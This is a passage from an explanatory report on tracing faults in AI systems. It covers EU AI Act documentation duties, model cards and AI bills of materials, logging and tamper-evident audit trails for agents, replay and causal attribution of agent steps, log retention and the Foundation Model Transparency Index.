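| Training method | Nothing | The main stages, the techniques and the aim of the optimisation |
| Origin of the data | Six boxes to tick, such as "web crawling" and "user data" | How the provider obtained and selected the data |
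| Content of the data | A description of how the provider cleaned and processed it | Its subjects, languages and regions |
| Bias | Nothing | Steps taken to detect bias in the data |

The form gives downstream developers what they need to connect a model to a product, but little that would help them trace a fault. A firm that suspected a reward signal had caused the fault would find no mention of rewards in the part of the form it receives. It could ask the provider for more. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, if the firm needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A question about whether raters preferred confident answers arguably qualifies, but the provider could still refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

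The same chapter requires signatories to update the documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The old versions would help someone investigating an old complaint, but downstream developers are entitled only to the current one.

Firms that build on open-weight models may get even less. Article 53 exempts providers from this duty if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and exempt providers must still publish a summary of their training data. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose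 open-weight models appear in many products, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

A company that fine-tunes a model can become a provider under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on customer-service chats would fall far below that, but Cursor's Composer 2 would probably qualify. If about a quarter of its total computing power went into the Kimi base, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then have to document only its own changes, not Moonshot's work.

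The Act asks for much more about high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, though the EU has postponed these duties. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical file must contain:

- any pre-trained models from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- datasheets covering the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data
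- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime

This list is close to the one that someone tracing a fault would write. But the European Commission's *Article 11* says the file is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so it gives deployers no right to the file. Small and medium-sized firms may also use a simplified form. A firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model can explain its own design choices, but its part of the documentation form doesn't include the base model's. It would have to request those, arguing that it needs them to comply with the Act.

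### Using the documents to find a fault

Suppose the software firm behind the refund chatbot moves to a new version of its open-weight base model and fine-tunes it on the same conversations as before. Within a week, the chatbot starts inventing shop policies. It tells one customer that the shop matches competitors' prices and another that gift cards never expire.

The firm has the developer's model card for the base model, and its own build software has produced a bill of materials for the fine-tuned model. The table covers both documents, with invented entries.

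| Field | Entry | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model card** | | | |
| Intended use | General assistant, including customer support | An obviously unsuitable model | Every specific cause |
| Maximum input | 32,000 tokens | The model's own limit, since the chatbot's longest prompt is 9,000 | A lower limit in the serving software |
| Suggested temperature | 0.3 | Nothing, since the chatbot runs at 1.0 | Too much randomness in the answers |
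| Test results | 91% on questions about a supplied document, up from 88% | A general decline in reading ability | Questions that the document doesn't answer |
| Training data | Web pages, licensed text and synthetic text | Nothing | Other shops' policies, or another model's habits |
| Training method | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human ratings | Nothing | Raters who preferred a confident answer to "I don't know" |
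| Limitations | May state false information | Nothing | Every cause |
| **Bill of materials** | | | |
| Base model | Version 2.1, previously 2.0 | Nothing | Anything that differs between the versions |
| File hash | Matches the one the developer published | A damaged or substituted download | Compression by the host when it loads the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | Same hash as for the last release | New or edited examples | Old examples that affect the new base differently |
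| Fine-tuning settings | Unchanged | An accidental change of setting | Settings that suited only the old base |
| Software | New version of the library that formats prompts | Nothing | Misplaced markers between the policy page and the question |

Using the documents, the firm has ruled out a bad download, new training examples and changed settings. It has also found two possible causes that are easy to test. It can lower the temperature to 0.3 and, separately, return to the old formatting library, asking the same questions many times after each change.

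If the chatbot still invents policies, the firm can give the same prompts to both versions of the base model, without any fine-tuning, and include questions that the shop's policy page doesn't answer. If version 2.1 gives made-up answers where version 2.0 gives none, the problem probably began in the developer's training. The card doesn't help any further, because "web pages, licensed text and synthetic text" would describe the training data of most language models.

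If both base versions behave well, the fine-tuning examples become the likelier cause, even though they haven't changed. The bill of materials identifies the file exactly but doesn't describe its contents. A datasheet would, and it might show that the conversations came from 40 different shops, some of which match prices. The old base model may have learned little from those examples and the new one more.

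Both documents describe only the model, so neither covers the system prompt or the search tool that fetches the policy page. If an employee edited the prompt in the same week, the firm would need its own change log to notice the edit.

The firm can also trust some entries more than others. It can recalculate the file hash itself, and its build software recorded the fine-tuning settings as they were used. But it has to rely on the developer's account of the training data and test results.

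### How complete the documents are

In practice, many fields are blank or nearly so. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared model cards with what ethical guidelines say developers should document. The paper lists 43 requirements, drawn from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. The earlier studies had praised five of the cards, which together covered 13 of the requirements. The other five, from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, covered 11.

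These totals overstate how complete the individual cards are, because a requirement counted if even one card in the group met it. All ten cards gave information about training or evaluation quality. None covered where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed the training data, how it logged changes to the model and data, or trade-offs between competing design goals. Ten cards are too few to represent a whole industry, but the template explains some of the gaps. The original model card framework includes only 20 of the 43 requirements, and the origin of the training data is not among them.

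Larger surveys find similar gaps. Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Only 32.7% of the training sections discussed data, or about 24% of all cards.

By 2025 a larger share of models had cards. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found them for 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of 238 words. But cards tend to get shorter as developers build on each other's models. A parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". This makes tracing harder, because each round of fine-tuning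 adds data and settings that also need documenting. A short card might still be adequate if it linked to a good one for the parent.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much information a program could extract from Hugging Face pages. They used OWASP's generator to produce bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, but every bill earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and a serial number. The average bill earned only about 6 of the 30 points for information from the model card.

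| Information | Share of the 97,940 bills |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A company that checked only whether the field was filled in would have passed almost all the bills.

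Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. It found no statement of intended use for any model, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limited ability to extract information may affect which fields appear. Their results show what a program can read automatically, and a patient person could find more.

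Coverage also varies between samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while roughly 60% covered unsuitable uses. This is much better coverage than the larger surveys found, though technical subjects were again covered best.

Developers have some reason to write for prospective users rather than investigators. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat cards as marketing. Good test results and a working code example can attract users. A list of abandoned reward signals would attract fewer, but it would be more useful to someone investigating a failure.

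### Documents written after the fact

Even a complete model card can mislead readers about how a model was developed. Ojewale and colleagues object that model cards, datasheets and system cards are snapshots, often compiled by hand from internal notes and dashboards around the time of release. By then the developer knows which choices worked. It can write "we trained the model on a carefully selected mixture" and leave out three failed training runs, a reward that someone changed halfway through and a dataset included because of a deadline. That summary might be defensible, but it omits the details that would help an investigator most.

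The experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how easy it is to write a respectable model card afterwards. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote all 42 cards in about 40 minutes each. The cards averaged nearly 600 words, around three times the typical length at the time. They may well have helped users, but someone outside the development team can't record decisions that the team never wrote down.

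Developers can generate these documents from records made during development. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that fills in an SPDX bill of materials by combining data from a developer's pipeline with text from a language model. *AIBoMGen* produces the bill while the model trains. It records the datasets, the software environment and file hashes, then signs the result so that later edits are detectable. Engineers then don't have to remember which version of the data went into the final run.

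Automation can also fill fields that people tend to skip. In the 2022 survey, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and training tools had generated 542 of those. A tool can easily report estimated emissions, but it can't supply a team's reasons for choosing one reward over another.

Generating documents from run records therefore works best for names, versions, hashes and settings. It would have captured the topic proportions used for Olmo 3, but not the assumption behind them, unless somebody had entered it. A language model asked to complete a "reasons" field might give a plausible explanation that nobody on the team had considered. It would be safer to leave the field blank, or to have the person who makes a decision write a sentence that day about the decision and the options they rejected.

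## Logging a running system so that its decisions can be reconstructed

A model card describes a model in general, but an investigator often has to explain a single decision. That requires a log, a record that software writes automatically while a system runs. Suppose the shop now lets its chatbot pay refunds as well as answer questions. On 3 March it refunds €80 for a jacket that arrived 47 days earlier, although the shop allows returns for only 30 days. Whether an investigator can find out why depends on what the software logged at the time.

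### What to record for one model call

A useful entry for a single call to the model might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11 UTC | Which releases were live |
| Request ID | r-7731, in conversation c-204 | The same request in the host's own log |
| Model version | The exact name the server reported | An update that nobody announced |
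| Prompt version | Release 41, with its hash | An edit to the instructions |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, limit of 800 tokens, all defaults | A changed default |
| Input | The whole text sent to the model | Missing or garbled context |
| Retrieved text | The returns page, with its date and hash | An outdated source |
| Output | The full answer, and why the model stopped | An answer that something cut short |
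| Server | Pool, hardware and software version | A fault on some machines only, as in the server-pool example |

The log should record the input as the finished text, after the harness has put it together. If it holds only a template with a gap for the policy page, a reader can't tell that the search tool filled the gap with last year's page. The server's token count is also worth logging. If the firm sent 9,000 tokens and the server counted 8,192, some software dropped 808 of them on the way.

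### What to record for an agent

An agent handling a request such as a refund works through a trajectory, which is a sequence of model calls, retrievals and tool calls. An early mistake can pass through several steps that look correct before it does any harm, so the log has to connect the steps.

| Step | Uses output of | Type | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Model call | Asks for the order, the policy and any notes on the customer |
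| 2 | 1 | Tool call | Order system gives the delivery date, 15 January |
| 3 | 1 | Retrieval | Search tool returns last year's page, which allows 60 days |
| 4 | 1 | Memory read | A note from December: "prefers refunds to vouchers" |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | Model call | Concludes that day 47 is within the limit |
| 6 | 5 | Approval | Employee 12 approves after four seconds |
| 7 | 5, 6 | Tool call | Payment system sends €80 |

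With this log, an investigator can trace the payment to the old page in a minute or two. If the log held only the model calls, the investigator would see output stating that 47 days was within the limit, and might start looking for a fault in the model's arithmetic.

When a system reads a memory, the log should identify the conversation that created it, so that a reviewer can trace its origin. When an employee approves an action, the log should record what the employee saw. This helps a reviewer tell whether the employee clicked too quickly or the screen showed only a name and an amount. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals, waivers and the reasons for them recorded in the same trail as the technical events, instead of in emails.

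Engineers can use an existing format for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, describes each operation as a span, a timed record with named fields, and joins the spans of one task into a trace. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the field names so that engineers can read logs from different suppliers together. The conventions include names for the model requested and the model that answered (which can differ), the temperature, the random seed, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. They also define types of span for running an agent and for calling a tool. In the versions published during 2025, the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so field names could change.

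A firm that only switches the conventions on will miss much of what it needs. By default, they leave out prompts and answers because these can be long and sensitive, so the log would show that a 9,000-token request produced a 40-token answer, but not the promise of 60 days in that answer. A span's parent is the operation that started it, which may not be the one whose output it used. Steps 2 to 7 could all have the agent as their parent, so the firm would have to add the "uses output of" column. Many firms also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. If they keep 1%, the trace of the disputed refund will usually be missing. Some firms keep every trace that contains an error, but that doesn't cover a refund processed without one.

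### Making later changes detectable

A log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. Someone at the software firm might want to change "60 days" to "30 days" in the retrieval entry, which would hide the search tool's mistake and make the model look at fault. Ojewale and colleagues therefore define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record.

A common way to do this is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash. In a toy version simple enough to work out by hand, each hash is the last three digits of the sum of one number from the entry and seven times the previous hash.

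| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after changing 60 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Page allows 60 days | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 2. Customer is on day 47 | 47 | 7 × 60 + 47 = 467 | 7 × 30 + 47 = 257 |
| 3. Agent refunds €80 | 80 | 7 × 467 + 80 → 349 | 7 × 257 + 80 → 879 |

If the forger changes only the first entry, its hash no longer matches. If the forger also recalculates all the hashes, the last one becomes 879 instead of 349. With this toy hash, the forger can bring the last hash back to 349 by also raising the refund to €550. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find a second change that cancels out the first.

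The hash chain doesn't protect the log if the firm holds the only copy, because the firm could replace the whole log and nobody else would know that the last hash used to be 349. The firm has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, at regular intervals. If it sends one every hour, it can still rewrite any entries made since the last one it sent.

Like FG-Trac's published hash, a hash chain can't show that the entries were true or that the log is complete. An entry may say "approved by employee 12" when a script clicked the button. Independent records are the best check on both accuracy and completeness. If the shop's bank statement lists an €80 refund with no matching entry, the log is incomplete even if its hashes match.

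### Why a replay can go differently

Investigators can read a log to see what happened, but to test why it happened, they have to rerun the system with something changed. The test is informative only if rerunning the system unchanged would give the original result, and often it doesn't.

Models usually pick tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but the answers can still differ. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the next one.

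The cause was the number of other requests the server was handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds up long sums. As in training, rounding then changes the totals slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one ranks higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. When the software added in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This holds only for one type of chip and one version of the software, and most customers control neither.

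Small differences between replays add up over a long trajectory. If each model call has a 95% chance of coming out the same, and the calls are independent, a trajectory with 20 calls will repeat exactly only 36% of the time. An investigator should replay the unchanged run many times before testing an intervention. If the outcome changes in 10% of those replays, a change in 8% of replays after an intervention is little evidence that the intervention had an effect.

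Tools cause a different problem, because a replay calls them on live systems that may have changed since the original run. If the shop has corrected its returns page since March, the replayed agent will read the new page and refuse the refund, and the fault will seem to have vanished. A replay that does reproduce the fault will pay the customer another €80 unless someone disconnects the payment system. The usual solution is to return each tool's recorded result instead of calling the tool. This works until the replayed agent makes a call that the original agent never made, for which there is no recorded result. Mahale wants every tool labelled in advance according to whether rerunning it is harmless, reversible or unsafe, and wants the log to show each time a replay blocks one.

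### Which step caused the outcome?

Suppose the investigator can replay the run. A natural test is to redo one step, let the rest of the run continue, and see how much the outcome changes on average. Mahale uses a chain of four steps to show that this test can blame a step that did nothing. The chain is abstract, but it can be told as a refund:

- Step 0 picks one of two greetings at random. The greeting has no effect on the outcome.
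- Step 1 retrieves the old returns page (1) or the current one (0), each half the time.
- Step 2 picks one of two layouts at random. This has no effect either.
- Step 3 normally acts on the page, paying (1) if it is the old one and refusing (0) if it is the current one. It does this with probability q = 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is y = w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₃, where a₁ and a₃ are the results of steps 1 and 3 and w = 0.5. Showing the customer the old page and paying the refund each add half a point of harm. In the original run, the system retrieved the old page in step 1 and paid the refund in step 3, so y was 1.

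The result of the test depends on whether the steps after the redone one make new random draws or repeat those from the original run.

| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2. Layout | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3. Payment | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the greeting scores as badly as the retrieval. When the investigator redoes the greeting, step 1 also chooses a page again, and it picks the current page half the time. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, just as it does when the investigator redoes the retrieval itself, so the score attributes to the greeting the effect of a later choice. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more replays would not separate them.

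With the original randomness, step 1 retrieves the same page whatever the greeting, so the greeting correctly scores 0. When the investigator redoes the retrieval, half the attempts return the old page and change nothing. The other half return the current page, which leads step 3 to refuse, and the outcome drops from 1 to 0. The average effect is −0.50.

However, this version of the test can miss the retrieval's effect. On about one run in ten, step 3 does the opposite of what the page implies. If this happened with the old page, the agent refused the refund and y was 0.5, all of it from showing the page. When the investigator switches to the current page and keeps step 3's randomness, step 3 again does the opposite of what the page implies and pays. y loses the half point for the page but gains a half point for the payment, so it stays at 0.5. The retrieval therefore scores 0 even though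 it affected both halves of the outcome.

To see this hidden effect, the investigator can keep the original action at step 3 and change only the page. The average outcome then falls by 0.25. The difference between this direct effect and the total shows how much of the retrieval's influence passed through later decisions. The estimate is less reliable when the agent would be unlikely to take the original action after seeing the new page. In the original run, step 3 paid, so the investigator would have to assume that the agent saw the current page and still paid, which it would do only one time in ten.

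The exact zero depends on the two halves having equal weight. Mahale tried five other values of w, and none gave an exact zero. But other weights can also mislead, since with w = 0.4 the same kind of run gives the retrieval a score of +0.10, as if fetching the old page had slightly reduced the harm.

A score of 0 can also mean that the test changed nothing. If a search tool always returns the same page for the same query, redoing the step will return that page again, and the score will be 0 however much damage the page did. The investigator has to check how often the redone step produced a different result and, if it never did, substitute another page by hand.

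Even with a perfect test, someone who reports "the cause" of an outcome should say whether they mean the last step that could still have changed it or the step with the largest effect. An earlier method by Jaineet Shah identifies the first of these. In Mahale's comparison, it identified the payment in all 60 runs, while the retrieval had the largest effect with the original randomness in 52 of them. Both answers are reasonable, because the shop could add a check before each payment or repair the search tool.

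### What the log needs for this test

The test works only if the log contains the right information, and Mahale derives a list of requirements from it.

| What to record | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and whose output each one used | Everything before the tested step has to stay the same |
| Each step's type, input and output | The replacement has to differ from a known original |
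| The source of each random choice | Later steps have to repeat their original draws |
| The probabilities behind each choice | They help keep two slightly different runs together |
| Model, software and hardware versions | Otherwise a difference may come from the server |
| What each tool read, and when | The replay has to face the same outside world |
| The rule for scoring the outcome, with no model in it | A model acting as judge would add its own randomness |

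The source of the randomness is easy to record during a run but impossible to add later. Saving one seed for the whole run isn't enough, because many programs take random numbers in order from a single stream. If the changed run makes one extra call, every later step gets a number meant for a different step, and the fresh-randomness problem returns without anyone noticing. Mahale solves this by calculating each random number from the trajectory's ID and the step's position, so that step 3, for example, always gets the number meant for it.

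A replay that uses the original random number may still pick a different token. Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.20, "45" a probability of 0.40 and "60" a probability of 0.40. The software lays these out in order between 0 and 1, so a random number of 0.61 falls in the range for "60". If a small change in the input moves the probabilities to 0.22, 0.40 and 0.38, the same 0.61 picks "45".

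A method called maximal coupling avoids most of these accidental switches by keeping the original token as often as the new probabilities allow. Here it would keep "60" 95% of the time (0.38 / 0.40). In simulations where the old and new probabilities disagreed by 18%, Mahale found that maximal coupling kept the same choice 82% of the time. Reusing the random number alone kept it between 63% and 0.4% of the time, and did worst with vocabularies as large as those of real models.

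Saving all the probabilities would take a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, an answer of 500 tokens would need 100 megabytes. An investigator who can reproduce the original computation exactly could recalculate them instead. Many customers of closed models can do neither, because the provider doesn't give them the full probabilities or control over the random draws.

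These results come from a toy model. Real trajectories have many more steps, noisier outcomes and choices that don't resemble coin flips, and Mahale has not tested the coupling results on a language model. Mahale also planned an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight are the ones that cause decisions, but had no live regulated system to run it on. The chain shows that a log can list every step in order and still not be enough to find the cause, but it can't show how often that happens in practice.

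### How well language models find the failing step

A quicker approach is to give the log to a language model and ask where things went wrong. Researchers test this on failed runs in which people have already marked the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that step, and agent accuracy is how often it picks any step by the right agent, which is easier. If the search agent acted at steps 3, 8 and 15 and made its mistake at step 8, a guess of step 15 counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy.

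Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the best-known benchmark for attributing failures in multi-agent systems, in 2025. Their best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the step where the error occurred 14.2% of the time. Mahale points out that the headline figure averages four results, so it shouldn't be read as the accuracy to expect on any one kind of log. Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When, but step accuracy is still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every one of them.

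The test sets are also small. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses one with 184 failed runs, all by agents running on GPT-4o, now an old model. With so few runs, chance alone can move a step accuracy of 14% by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

An investigator rarely has the correct answer to the agent's task, so *BLADE* (2026) withholds it from the methods it compares. It also removes any labels that would reveal where researchers had planted an error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a measure of accuracy that counts a guess as correct if it is within a set number of steps of the error. For a person who is going to read the log anyway, an approximate location may be nearly as useful as the exact step.

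A single label can also be too simple, since the refund would not have happened without both an outdated page and a careless approval. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models name the steps that contributed to a failure, explain each one and propose what the agent should have done. GPT-5.1 then scores the explanations against human ones. The models ranked largely the same under two other judges, which makes the ranking more trustworthy but doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

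These benchmarks measure agreement with the people who labelled the runs, who can also misread a log. Given the error rates, it makes sense to treat a model's answer as a suggestion about which step to redo first.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness would count as high-risk, though a refund chatbot normally would not. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and letting deployers monitor its operation.

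The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The Article has no such list for credit scoring. Mahale concludes that a provider could log enough for all three purposes and still be unable to say which retrieval, tool call or model call determined the outcome of a particular application.

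These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The regulation's text, on EUR-Lex, attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. Under the same text, a system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore launch a credit agent in November 2027 and never come under Article 12 unless it significantly changed the agent's design.

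Mahale argues that the delay leaves a gap. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 has given people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, and Article 73 has required providers to investigate serious incidents. But neither deployers nor providers yet have a duty under the Act to keep the logs that would help them explain decisions or investigate incidents. A bank might reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also delayed, so it is unclear whether these rights apply in practice before December 2027. Even a full explanation under Article 86 would cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not the step where the agent went wrong.

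Two standards are supposed to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and connects it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version of that standard as still a final draft.

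The European standards bodies are behind schedule. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave providers six months before the rules apply. The European Commission also has to review each standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it can presume they comply with the law.

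The published part of the European draft defines traceability more narrowly than an investigator would like. It says logs under Article 12 should allow a provider or authority to verify that a system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A credit agent could pass that check even if it had refused someone credit because it retrieved the wrong document.

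The 2025 draft of the international standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists a wide range of events that trigger logging, such as unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks and human interventions. But VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes the information each entry must hold largely in terms of errors: error codes, severity, retries and recovery. An agent that confidently applies the wrong policy generates none of these. The ISO/IEC draft states that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

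### How long to keep logs

Under the AI Act, a provider has to keep the technical documentation describing a high-risk system's design for ten years, but must keep the logs of what the system did for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Data protection law can change the period for logs. Six months can easily be too short. In the health system imagined by Ojewale and colleagues, reviewers noticed the late follow-ups only months after the assistant's launch, when the earliest logs might already be gone.

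Mahale proposes keeping the logs as long as the documentation. Storage would not be the main obstacle. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, with ten model calls in each and 36 kilobytes of text per call. The logs would take up 36 gigabytes a month, or a little over 4 terabytes in ten years, which would fit on a single hard drive.

Privacy is a much stronger objection. Those 4 terabytes would contain names, addresses and whatever else customers had typed, such as an illness that explained a late return. The longer a company keeps the log, the more personal data thieves and curious employees could find in it. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and Mahale acknowledges not having examined how a ten-year log would fit with that law. White & Case reported in July 2026 that proposed changes to the law were still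 under negotiation.

A firm can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. Versions, settings, times and server names contain little personal information and are often enough to show when a fault began and which releases it affected. The firm could keep those for years and delete the conversations after some months. If the hash chain covers a hash of each conversation rather than the text itself, deleting the text won't break the chain. If a customer later produces their own copy of the conversation, the firm can check it against the hash. The firm should mix a secret random value into each hash, because otherwise anyone could test guesses such as "60 days" until one matched.

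Once the firm deletes the input and the retrieved page, nobody can replay the decision or redo any of its steps. So the firm should keep full records longer where harm is serious or slow to appear, and stop deleting a case's records as soon as someone complains. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the European draft similarly requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

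A long retention period does not help if each company holds a different part of the record and nothing connects the parts. The Act requires providers to keep logs only if those logs are under their control. In the refund case, the shop has the approval, the software firm has the prompt and the retrieved page, and the cloud host has the server record. The shop and the firm could keep their logs for ten years and still not learn which machine answered on 3 March, because the host deleted its part in September. The three companies would have to agree to use the same request ID and retention period before anything went wrong.

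## Judging what developers disclose to the public

Developers normally keep their training records and logs private, so everyone else has to rely on published statements. A simple way to judge a statement is to ask what a reader could check with it or do differently because of it.

Disclosures differ in whether a reader can check them or act on them. If a developer publishes the name of its crawler, the program that collects web pages for training, and a way to opt out, website owners can search their logs for that name and block the crawler. IBM has published an estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Outsiders can't check that figure, but a company planning to train a similar model could use it in a budget. Google has written that, "as appropriate", it releases models in layers that "may start with testing internally". That would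 be true of almost any release, so it gives a reader nothing to check or act on.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what AI developers disclose. It gives points for disclosing crawler names, model costs and release stages alike, and it counted Google's statement as a disclosure.

### How the index works

A foundation model is roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model. The index began in 2023 and is run from Stanford University. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

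- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, test results, risks and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use, including usage policies, monitoring and effects on society.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports on their own flagship models, and the team used public documents to write reports on six more. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to the information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

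An AI agent also searched for information on the six companies that had not written reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed, but for 8 it missed material that they had found. If specialists overlook that much, an ordinary customer probably has little chance of finding it.

| Edition | Where the information came from | Companies | Average | Highest |
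|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Public documents collected by the team | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Reports by the companies, with the same indicators | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Seven company reports and six by the team, with revised indicators | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new method, because companies used their reports to publish new information. In 2025 the team kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its language model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, requiring only the five largest data sources of a given kind instead of all of them.

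Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from the team scoring a different set of companies. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only five or six points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed and two of the nine no longer wrote their own reports.

Individual answers are better evidence that some companies now disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025, neither company answered the question it had answered the year before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page.

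### Results from December 2025

The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. The table's last two columns show how many of the data indicators each company satisfied. "Data acquisition" covers how the developer obtained its data, while "data properties" covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it.

| Company | Model scored | Weights published | Total score | Data acquisition | Data properties |
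|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 | 33% | 0% |
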